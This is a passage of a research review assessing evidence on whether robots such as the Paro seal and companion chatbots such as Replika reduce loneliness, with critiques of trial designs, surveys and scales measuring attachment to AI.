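How much an AI outperforms human writers also depends on who those writers are. The students in Kleinert and colleagues' laboratory had about 90 seconds per question and no instructions to build a relationship. The psychologist Mark Thornton compares a language model's sympathy to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. By that reasoning, a model should do better than a typical stranger but not necessarily than a friend who knows what to say.

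The effect of the label depends on people's beliefs, which better models change only indirectly. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that the benefits they found may shift as people gain experience with AI. In February 2025 they asked 199 people what they expected of humans and AI systems in general, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Expected capacity | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| To judge people negatively | 6.20 | 3.76 |
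| To show empathy | 6.41 | 2.69 |

People expected so little empathy from an AI that it easily exceeded their expectations, which made its support seem more effective in Raveendhran and Foulk's later studies. Like a novelty effect, that advantage should shrink once people know what to expect. The relief from judgement may not last either, because the average expectation that an AI can judge people was already close to the middle of the scale, and products that remember what users tell them could raise it.

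Telling people that they are chatting with a human may also have less effect than it used to, because many apparently no longer believe that there is a human at the other end of a text chat. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, participants rated how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine. The average rating was 5.92 among those who had talked to a chatbot, 5.12 among those who had talked to a person through a computer, and 3.10 among those who had met a person face to face.

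In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people found a supposedly human reply less empathic the more they suspected that an AI had helped to write it. In British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, says she expects messages to seem less sincere as people come to assume that they are all AI-generated. If she is right, future experiments could find a smaller gap between replies labelled human and replies labelled AI, even though people feel no closer to AI than before.

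## Randomised trials: the Paro seal and companion chatbots

Researchers use randomised trials to test whether a machine comforts people over weeks, because someone who feels better after a kind message may be just as lonely a month later. In these trials, chance decides who gets the machine. Other comparisons are hard to interpret, because lonely people may seek out a companion chatbot, and care staff may offer a robot seal to the residents they expect to enjoy it. Randomly formed groups differ at the start only by luck, so if a later difference is too large to be luck, it probably comes from what only one group received.

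The meaning of a difference between groups depends on what the comparison group received. A care-home resident who gets a robot seal three afternoons a week also gets a visitor, something soft to hold and a break in the day. Comparing the seal with usual care measures the effect of all these together, while comparing it with the same seal switched off measures only what the robot's behaviour adds. Similarly, a chatbot may seem helpful compared with sitting alone but no better than keeping a diary.

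### The seal with its robotics switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports what was then the largest Paro trial, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomised whole homes because residents of the same home might have come across each other's seals. Nine homes got Paro, ten got a Paro with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued their usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, left for 15 minutes and then collected it. In earlier studies, a helper had stayed in the room and might have produced the benefits.

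The team filmed residents before the trial, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the sessions stopped. Coders timed how long each resident looked pleased, agitated and so on. The researchers compared the 15 minutes with the seal to the 15 minutes before it arrived. Care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire.

The paper's headline results are misleading because they appear to average a measurement from before the trial with one from week 10. For example, Paro's advantage over usual care in pleasure was 0.04 points before the trial and 2.19 points in week 10, and the headline figure is 1.12. Including the earlier measurement roughly halves any real effect. It also makes chance differences at the start look like effects. Before anyone received a seal, the switched-off seal group already scored 3.64 points lower than the usual care group on blank expressions, and the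 headline results present a 3.58-point difference as a reduction due to the switched-off seal.

The week-10 results do not have this problem. In the table, a positive number means the first of the two groups did better, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Week 10 | Paro against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care | Paro against switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 2.2 (0.5 to 3.9) | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | 1.2 (−0.7 to 3.1) |
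| Fewer blank expressions | 4.1 (−0.5 to 8.7) | 3.5 (−1.6 to 8.7) | 0.6 (−3.4 to 4.6) |
| Less agitation on film | 6.1 (1.4 to 10.7) | 4.8 (−0.3 to 9.9) | 1.2 (−4.0 to 6.5) |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | 3.9 (−0.5 to 8.3) | 2.7 (−2.5 to 7.9) | 1.2 (−3.8 to 6.2) |

Compared with usual care, Paro increased pleasure and reduced filmed agitation by about a third of a standard deviation each. It was not clearly better than the switched-off seal on any of the four measures, nor was the switched-off seal clearly better than usual care. The central estimates suggest that a soft object accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction in filmed agitation and a little under half of the extra pleasure, but the intervals are wide enough to allow almost any split. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may work well where money is short, which is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't establish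 it.

Anger, anxiety and sadness did not differ significantly between any two groups in week 10. The staff ratings are the weakest measure, because many staff filled in only part of the questionnaire or none of it.

The robot's behaviour clearly drew more attention. Residents looked at the working Paro more than at the switched-off one, by 0.59 standard deviations in week 1 and 0.68 in week 10. By week 10 they also talked with it more, by 0.30 standard deviations. They did not use it significantly more to engage with other people.

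Residents showed 5.5 points more pleasure with the working Paro than with the switched-off one in week 1, but only 1.6 more in week 5 and 1.2 more in week 10, and the last two differences were not significant. Moyle and colleagues call this decline a novelty effect, and by week 15 they found no remaining benefit. Residents kept watching the robot after most of the extra pleasure had gone, so attention is a poor measure of comfort.

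### Other Paro trials

*How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, a 2019 meta-analysis, pooled the few Paro trials that reported comparable outcomes. In the two trials that could be pooled for agitation, Paro reduced it by 0.32 standard deviations compared with standard care (interval 0.04 to 0.61). Four trials together found no significant effect on depression (0.09, interval −0.21 to 0.39). Because both figures compare Paro with standard care, they can't show whether any benefit came from the robot itself or from having a soft toy or a visit. The review found only one study of agitation that compared a robot with a toy, a pilot with a robotic cat, which reported no significant effect.

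Other reviews list more benefits. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 review, cites two studies in which people felt less lonely with Paro and three in which their quality of life held steady or improved over seven to ten weeks. But a list of positive results doesn't show the average effect size. Many of the early studies were also very small. For example, *Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment* includes a 2013 trial by Moyle's group that compared supervised Paro sessions with a reading group among 17 residents.

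Moyle's group also had residents wear activity armbands. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 meta-analysis, reports that the residents' daytime and night-time step counts fell more with Paro. Fewer steps could mean less restless pacing, but they could also mean less exercise for people with an average age of 85.

Average results may hide differences between residents. In a study described in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. The researchers therefore advised care homes not to use it with highly agitated residents, though these are presumably the residents staff most want to calm.

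### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The chatbot trials that found the clearest benefits measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026), De Freitas and colleagues asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3 and by 7.1 among those who talked to another participant. It rose by 4.9 among those who sat alone without a device.

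Sitting alone made people lonelier, so anything compared with it looks more effective than it is. Watching YouTube is a fairer comparison. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points in the YouTube group, but with only 37 people the drop was not quite significant, and the researchers concluded that YouTube didn't help. The chatbot may well have helped more than YouTube, but the groups were too small to tell.

A later experiment by the same team used controls more like the switched-off seal. The researchers gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4: a warm companion called Jessie, a general assistant told to be formal and impersonal, or a chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

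| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Warm companion | 36.3 | 27.5 |
| Impersonal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 |
| Grammar and arithmetic only | 36.6 | 37.1 |

The warm companion reduced loneliness by 0.38 standard deviations more than the assistant did, so what a chatbot writes matters a good deal, at least over fifteen minutes. The assistant is a better comparison than the chatbot that would discuss only grammar, because that refusal may be irritating. People who talked to the companion also felt far more heard, and the researchers think this explains most of the reduction in loneliness. That explanation is plausible but not established, because they did not vary feeling heard separately from everything else that made the companion warm.

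De Freitas and colleagues also ran a one-week trial with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. One group talked to it for 15 minutes a day, while the other only answered the daily loneliness questions. On average, people in the chatbot group rated their loneliness 5.9 points lower after a session than before it. Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, possibly because people took the questions as a sign that someone cared.

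The relief does not seem to have lasted from one day to the next. If it had, the chatbot group should have started its sessions less lonely than the group without a chatbot. Its loneliness score before chats averaged 36.6 over the week, while the other group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. The paper says that the companion reduced loneliness "over the course of a week", but its figures fit better with a brief drop that recurred each day.

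### Loneliness after weeks of chatting

Other researchers gave people a chatbot for longer and asked about loneliness in general, not just after a conversation. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted with a first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a GPT-4o mini chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

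Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a stranger, and by about 2% both among those who chatted with Sam, the chatbot, and among those who wrote in a diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the diary group, the 2% fall among Sam's users might have looked like weak evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. But students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in the diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

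Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, which resembles Turkle's argument that people bond with whatever they look after. The trial didn't test Li's suggestion, however, because the human partners differed from Sam in other ways. For instance, a fellow first-year student might become a friend on campus, and just knowing that might make a student feel less lonely.

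In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 American adults either to use Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, satisfaction with social life or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

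People who attributed more of a mind to Replika were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships, but their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different. They may have rated Replika generously, as Nass's participants seemed to rate a computer, or the scale may have been too broad to detect a modest improvement.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger trial, from the research network CESifo, with 12,365 French adults. Half of them had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, and the rest went about their lives as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the others. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined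 to go out or call somebody.

Osmonbekov does not report how large these effects were. A trial with about 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference of roughly 0.05 standard deviations, which few people would notice in themselves. So the result is good evidence that the average effect was harmful, but it doesn't show that the typical user was harmed much.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most of them had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help.

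The reduction in loneliness was still there two weeks after people went back to using AI. If using AI makes people lonely, the loneliness should have returned. Perhaps the break started friendships or habits that outlasted it. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see people.

### Why the chatbot trials disagree

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Loneliness with AI |
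|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Answering questions only | Lower straight after each chat |
| Li | 2 weeks | A diary, or texting a stranger | Same as with the diary, higher than with the stranger |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| CESifo, as described by Osmonbekov | 4 weeks | Normal life | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Giving up AI assistants | Higher |

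Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers asked people about their loneliness. A person can feel less lonely after each conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month than at the start.

Trial size explains some of the remaining difference between the results. The French researchers' trial was large enough to detect a harm of 0.1 standard deviations, which Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed, so the two results may not conflict.

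The comparison groups also spent their time differently. In the Replika trial, they played Wordle, which also takes up ten minutes alone, so the trial measured the effect of talking to a chatbot instead of doing something else alone. If chatbots make people lonelier by using up time they would have spent with others, word games could do the same, and the comparison would not show the harm. The comparison group in the French trial had that time free, so that trial measured the effect of adding a chatbot to someone's day.

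The topic of conversation may matter as well. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those given prompts on personal topics ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything. The difference was very small, but it was in the same direction as the French result, where people also had personal conversations.

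Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all participants in Fang and colleagues' trial. Everyone used a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to it. The researchers suggest holidays and the season as possible causes. The same caution applies to a New York pilot that Osmonbekov mentions, in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness after talking to an AI chatbot. In De Freitas's one-week trial, loneliness fell even among people who only answered questions about it.

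### The seal and the chatbot side by side

The two sets of trials studied very different people. Moyle's residents were about 85 on average and had dementia, often severe. Many could not have followed a written conversation. The chatbot trials recruited students and adults who could use an app and fill in a survey. None of the trials tested a language model on the people Shibata designed Paro for.

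Total time with the machine was short in both the seal and the chatbot trials, and a devoted user of a companion chatbot may spend as long in one evening. Moyle's residents had about 26 sessions with the seal over ten weeks, or six and a half hours. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants to spend three and a half hours with the chatbot, and Fang's participants averaged about two and a half hours.

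The Paro trials measured comfort in a way that participants' expectations were less likely to bias. Moyle's team filmed residents' faces and behaviour, and residents with severe dementia were unlikely to guess what the researchers hoped to find. Nearly all the chatbot results rely on feelings reported by people who knew whether they had been talking to a chatbot. But film can't show whether a resident felt lonely.

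By this report's standard, the finding that a session with a machine can briefly comfort people **holds** for language models, though not yet for people with dementia. Residents with Paro showed more pleasure than residents without it, and people who talked to a warm chatbot felt less lonely than people who talked to an impersonal one. Li's students were in a better mood after a chat than after writing in a diary.

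The comfort may come from a different source with chatbots than with Paro. Paro's behaviour added pleasure at first, but by week 10 its effect on mood was not clearly different from a soft toy's. A chatbot can't be held, so any comfort has to come from its words. In De Freitas's one-week trial, the relief was greatest on the first day and then roughly steady for the other six. A week is too short to rule out the fading that Moyle's team saw between weeks 1 and 10.

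Two Paro studies reported that regular sessions made people less lonely over weeks. That finding **does not hold** for language models among students and adults in general. Li's chatbot did no better than a diary, and the French trial found the reverse. The claim is **untested** for isolated older people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, notes that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that AI companions might do more for people who have few.

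### Dependence and time with other people

A machine that comforts people might also make them dependent on it, or keep them from seeing other people. Fang's team measured emotional dependence with questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it, so theirs is one of the few trials to touch on attachment as this report defines it. Dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up more dependent, lonelier and less sociable.

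However, the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so we can't conclude from this pattern that heavy use caused the harm. Someone whose relationship is falling apart may talk to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier. Fang's team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for anything that went wrong during the four weeks.

The researchers did assign the type of chatbot. People who used a voice version became slightly less dependent than people who typed, and those with an expressive voice became no more dependent than those with a neutral one. This runs against the common worry that a more human-like machine creates more dependence. But the comparison adjusts for time spent, and the voices affected that time. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed. If an appealing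 voice creates dependence by keeping people talking, the adjustment removes part of the effect the comparison should measure.

Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversations and 60 carried on as normal. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. In the month-long trial that varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour, however, people grew sadder at the end of conversations. The two trials used different questions, and their wording may explain the different results.

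Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept going. Of the 65 Replika users, 14 (22%) said they had continued for at least a few days, compared with 40 of the 65 Wordle players (62%). The researchers take this as evidence that companion chatbots are no more addictive than other online activities. The result suggests that most people who are paid to try Replika don't feel compelled to keep using it. But millions of people play Wordle out of habit, which makes it a high baseline, and continued use is not the same as dependence.

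Six of the Replika users were still chatting when the researchers asked. Randomised trials measure what a chatbot does to most people well, but they can easily miss what it does to the few who fall in love with it. If a companion chatbot causes trouble for one user in fifty, a trial of this size would include one or two of them, and their results would barely affect the average. Trials also recruit people who did not choose the product. More than 70% of Fang's participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had used one ended the trial more dependent on ChatGPT.

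The evidence on whether chatbot users withdraw from people is also divided. The French chatbot users ate more meals alone and saw friends and family less, and Zhao's participants socialised more after they gave up AI. Chandra's daily users, however, said they increasingly liked spending time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three. The researchers asked whether people wanted "someone to talk to" or "company", without specifying human company. The answers could therefore reflect a renewed interest in other people or a desire for company that the chatbot had increased but not satisfied.

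None of the Paro trials described here measured dependence or withdrawal. Residents had little chance to overuse a seal that somebody else brought and took away. The greater risk in a care home may be that staff visit residents less often because the seal is there. Moyle and colleagues warn against using Paro to replace staff time, but they did not record whether staff visits changed.

The researchers did notice something close to distress at separation. Residents with Paro showed more anger than those receiving usual care in weeks 1 and 5. When the researchers reviewed the films, they traced this to a small number of residents. Some were angry because the seal had interrupted what they were doing or because other residents kept handling it, and some because the assistant had come to take it away.

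## Surveys, interviews and follow-up studies of companion chatbot users

Few people in the randomised trials had sought out a companion chatbot, and most of those given Replika soon stopped using it. Researchers have studied people who choose a companion chatbot and keep using it through interviews, surveys and analysis of their online posts. Much of this work covers Replika in years when its underlying software kept changing.

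### The main Replika studies

For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had made friends with their Replika. The friendships began superficially, out of curiosity. Users told the chatbot more as they came to trust it. Some later talked to it less often without valuing it less. Users liked that it was accepting and didn't judge them. Skjuve's group then followed 25 people for 12 weeks in *A Longitudinal Study of Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2022).

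Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina (2022) interviewed 14 users for *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*. They concluded that people who are distressed and lack company can become attached to a chatbot if its replies give them support, encouragement and a sense of security.

Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) read 582 posts about mental health from Reddit's Replika forum for *Too Human and Not Human Enough*. Some users had become emotionally dependent on Replika and felt that it had needs and emotions they had to look after. This fits Turkle's idea that people bond with what they nurture. It fits better than most evidence about chatbots does, because these users felt they had to care for Replika even though it didn't need feeding.

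The largest of these studies is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), in which Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. According to Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026), 90% of the students reported loneliness and 90% reported moderate to high social support. Three percent said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

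| Study | Sample | Collected | Replika's engine at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skjuve and colleagues (2021) | 18 interviews | 2020 at the latest | Mostly scripts, or an early language model if after March 2020 |
| Skjuve and colleagues (2022) | 25 people over 12 weeks | Early 2022 at the latest | Probably an early language model with scripts |
| Xie and Pentina (2022) | 14 interviews | 2021 at the latest | Probably an early language model with scripts |
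| Laestadius and colleagues (2022) | 582 forum posts | 2017 to 2021 | Every version from scripts to the company's own GPT-2 |
| Maples and colleagues (2024) | 1,006 survey responses | Late 2021 | The company's own GPT-2, with scripts |

Maples and colleagues call Replika "GPT3-enabled" in their title. But Replika had stopped using GPT-3 by late 2021, so the students they surveyed were probably talking to a much smaller model. Citing the survey as evidence about GPT-3 or its successors would probably attribute its findings to the wrong model.

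*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) cites several of these studies to show that emotional attachment to chatbots predates the current wave of language models. It does, but small language models were already writing many of Replika's replies by then, so the studies can't isolate attachment to scripted chatbots. They also provide little evidence about attachment to a chatbot that remembers last month's conversation.

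### The people a survey of current users leaves out

Skjuve's group interviewed people who had a friendship with Replika, which made sense because the group wanted to know how these friendships develop. The interviews can't show how often people who try Replika form one. A survey of current users has a milder version of the same problem, because the people who found the app useless have already left.

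Suppose 1,000 people download a companion app and 900 lose interest within a month. If 90 of the remaining 100 feel supported, a survey of current users will find that 90% feel supported, though those 90 people are only 9% of everyone who downloaded the app. The 900 who left might include people the app harmed as well as people it bored.

The loneliness figure is harder to interpret than the support figure, because lonely students may have sought out Replika or using it may have made them lonelier. Maples and colleagues found that their students were lonelier than typical student populations, which fits either explanation. Since 90% of the students were lonely and 90% were at least moderately supported, at least 80% were both. They may have been even lonelier before they downloaded the app, but a single survey can't show that.

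The source of the support is also unclear. Dolan describes it as support from the chatbot, but in their abstract Maples and colleagues mention only perceived social support, which could include support from friends and family.

The 3% is about 30 people, and their accounts deserve to be taken seriously. But nobody knows what would have happened to them without Replika, and students who quit the app feeling worse would not have received the survey. These studies recorded that many users believed Replika helped them, but did not establish that it reduced their loneliness or risk of suicide.

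Newer surveys often have the same limits. For example, *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions to study how age and attachment style related to intimacy with the chatbot. Such a sample can show how users differ from one another, but not how they differ from people who stopped using companions or never started.

Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, which means using AI too much or in harmful ways. Nearly all were surveys, and most of them questioned participants only once. More than half were of university students, and 17 came from China. Across the studies, people who depended on AI emotionally tended to be lonelier and more anxious about rejection in their relationships with people.

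People who are satisfied with a companion chatbot may also be dependent on it. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a study of Reddit posts and 21 interviews with Replika users. The users said that their AI friends eased loneliness and were always available, but also that they weren't sentient, tended to agree with the user and could become addictive. In a follow-up survey, people who relied on such apps too heavily were lonelier, but also reported more well-being from the relationship.

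People may not recognise their own use as companionship. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 92.9% of participants showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a single warm exchange could put someone in the first group even if they are right that they mostly use AI for help with essays. Still, a survey that asks people whether they have an AI companion will miss many who treat a chatbot as one.

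Lin and Hou interviewed seven students who regularly used ChatGPT and were in romantic relationships. One said, "I would tell ChatGPT things I would never tell him." Another admitted using it as a crutch to avoid being vulnerable with another person. Yet they all recognised its limits, and one called it "still just a machine". The interviews show that someone can confide in a chatbot rather than a partner without having bought a companion app or thinking of the chatbot as a friend, but seven people are too few to show how common this is.

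### Whether closeness fades

*Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?* (Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that closeness fades. In the study, 118 people chatted seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot that had won several prizes for human-like conversation, and filled in a questionnaire after each chat. Their feelings of friendship were low, and the signs of a developing relationship weakened over time.

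That decline looks like a novelty effect, but it may also result from the program's limited abilities. A person who chats with a scripted program seven times will start to notice that it repeats itself and misses references. A human friend who forgot most of each conversation would also become less appealing by the seventh.

For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.ai, an app where people talk to invented characters, and verified their use through screenshots or chat records. They then invited the users who had shared records of repeated conversations to talk once a week to a new, plain chatbot. It ran on the language model GPT-4.1, had a four-sentence instruction to be an AI companion and keep its replies short, and was given the text of each person's earlier sessions. Of the 110 people who started, 84 were still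 taking part in the fourth week.

Participants rated the new chatbot on the same questions they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how many points lower the new chatbot scored on a seven-point scale.

| Gap between own companion and new chatbot | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the bond, such as finding it irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
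| Expected distress without it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Depth of what they disclosed | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Attachment dipped in the second week and then recovered, as did most of the 22 ratings, whereas the ratings of Mitsuku had kept falling. But some of the recovery may have happened because 26 people dropped out, if they were the ones who liked the chatbot least.

Hwang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that users can develop the kind of companionship they have with their own AI in as few as four sessions. The gap in attachment between the new chatbot and people's own companions was already small after one conversation, when nobody could have formed a bond. People seem to have carried over their feelings about their own companion, which strongly predicted how they rated the new chatbot. By the fourth week, they still found the new chatbot much easier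 to replace than their own and expected to miss it less. Those two questions come closest to measuring what separates an attachment from a pleasant habit. Of the four ratings in the table, only depth of disclosure moved much closer to its level with people's own companions.

The study also can't show whether the bond with a person's own companion grows or fades, because the researchers measured that bond only once. Of the 167 people who shared their chat records, 139 had been talking to their companion for more than a month, so some people do keep talking to one past the first few weeks.

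The first survey may help explain why users stay. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 possible chains of influence from how users saw their companion to how it affected them. All were statistically significant except those that involved how positive people's disclosures were. A likely reason for so many significant results is that devoted users give high ratings to every question. When the researchers considered all the perceptions together, the one that stood out was agency, the belief that the companion could think, plan and remember. Seeing it as able to feel mattered less. If this is right, better models could deepen the bond without seeming any more emotional, because planning and remembering are among the abilities that have improved most.

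Other studies of language models had mixed results. In the month-long trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship, the quality of the relationship declined, but people became increasingly sad when conversations ended. Chandra's daily users became more attached to their chatbot over five weeks. The finding that closeness to a chatbot fades therefore **holds in a changed form**. People tend to enjoy a language model less as the novelty wears off, but other signs of a bond can grow in the same weeks. Croes and Antheunis did not see this growth with Mitsuku.

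### Loneliness over a year

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether heavier chatbot use comes before or after loneliness. The longest such study, published by Daniel Folk and Elizabeth Dunn in *Psychological Science* in 2026, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Moen (2026) summarises it in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, which is on the website of a company that sells its own app.

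When people increased their use of social chatbots, they later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use was not followed by a significant loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because they had not planned these analyses in advance.

Other problems in someone's life could still cause both the chatbot use and the later loneliness. But the French trial assigned chatbot use at random and also found that it made people lonelier on average, so the two studies support each other.

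*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also reports a meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that chatbot use and loneliness are linked in both directions. It is therefore plausible that there is a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become a little lonelier. The strength of any such cycle is unclear, and none of these results implies that it keeps getting worse.

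Moen also describes a study of 1,200 Chinese college students, surveyed three times about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by a chatbot tended to be less lonely in the next survey. But they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from other people.

Dunn had suggested that companions might help people more if they have few chances to meet others. The Chinese result and a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 both count against this. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), the users in that paper who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles presents this as proof that confiding in a machine lowers well-being. A simpler explanation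 is that people who are doing badly have more to confide, and those without friends confide it to a chatbot. Neither study tested the effect of giving an isolated person a companion, so Dunn's suggestion remains open.

### Whether the bond is attachment

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies from 2010 to 2025 to check what researchers had measured when they used words such as "attachment" and "addiction". Their review, which Dolan describes, appeared in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They sorted the studies by technology, separating robots from software and scripted chatbots from language models. They then compared the evidence with strict definitions, including the four functions of attachment.

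None of the 12 studies was enough to show attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. For example, in Maples's student survey, one of the 12, a lonely student who felt supported by Replika might have been using it as a safe haven, or might just have found it good company.

The review also has weaknesses. The team no longer had the records of its original literature search, so it verified each source, removed two and added one it had missed. The team doesn't claim that the 12 studies are a complete set, and they are spread over several technologies, with only a few for each. The conclusion that nobody has shown attachment is well supported, but some users may still be attached.

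Research on robots is no more advanced. Mitchell and Jeon, in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, found no settled definition of attachment in the field, so they also searched for words such as "rapport", "friend" and "companion". Seventeen of the 30 studies they reviewed took place in laboratories. Only six placed a robot with people in a home or home-like setting for a month or more, and four of those had 14 participants or fewer. The longest of the six lasted four months and had 13 participants.

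De Freitas takes the opposing view that users of AI companions show all four functions. Harvard D3, a university institute, summarised his argument and gave the example of a study in which 14 Replika users kept psychologically close to the chatbot throughout the day. This may be Xie and Pentina's study, which interviewed the same number of users. Their interviews are good evidence that some people describe a chatbot in the language of attachment. But Xie and Pentina used attachment theory to interpret the interviews and did not set up a test that the theory could have failed.

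Some functions have better evidence than others. Users clearly seek closeness, and many say they turn to a chatbot when distressed. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some grieve when a company changes their chatbot's personality. The function with the least evidence is the secure base, which would make people bolder, and the Chinese students who became more anxious about dealing with people suggest that a chatbot can have the opposite effect.

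Researchers never established that people formed attachments, strictly defined, to robots or early chatbots. They have not yet shown it with language models either, but few studies so far were designed to look for all four functions that define attachment.

### What the attachment scales measure

Several teams have written questionnaires to measure users' attachment to AI. *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) presents the AI Attachment Scale, developed in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. People who scored higher tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but also reported more positive well-being.

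The scale has 15 items in three groups. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial on disrupted bonds with AI, lists the groups as emotional closeness, social substitution and normative regard. Emotional closeness includes comfort, so it overlaps with the safe haven. Social substitution means talking to AI in place of people, which may result from a bond but isn't part of the definition of attachment. Normative regard means treating the AI with respect or moral concern, and a person could score highly on it out of good manners. None of the three groups covers distress at separation or a secure base. The scale may well be reliable, giving people similar scores when they take it twice, and still measure something other than attachment.

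Yang and the psychologist Atsushi Oshio at Waseda University (2025) began by asking whether generative AI serves the functions of attachment at all. Nearly 75% of their participants turned to AI for advice, and 39% saw it as a stable presence, according to Neuroscience News. The second finding is closer to what Bowlby meant by attachment. Seeking advice is a weak sign of it, because people also take advice from strangers and search engines.

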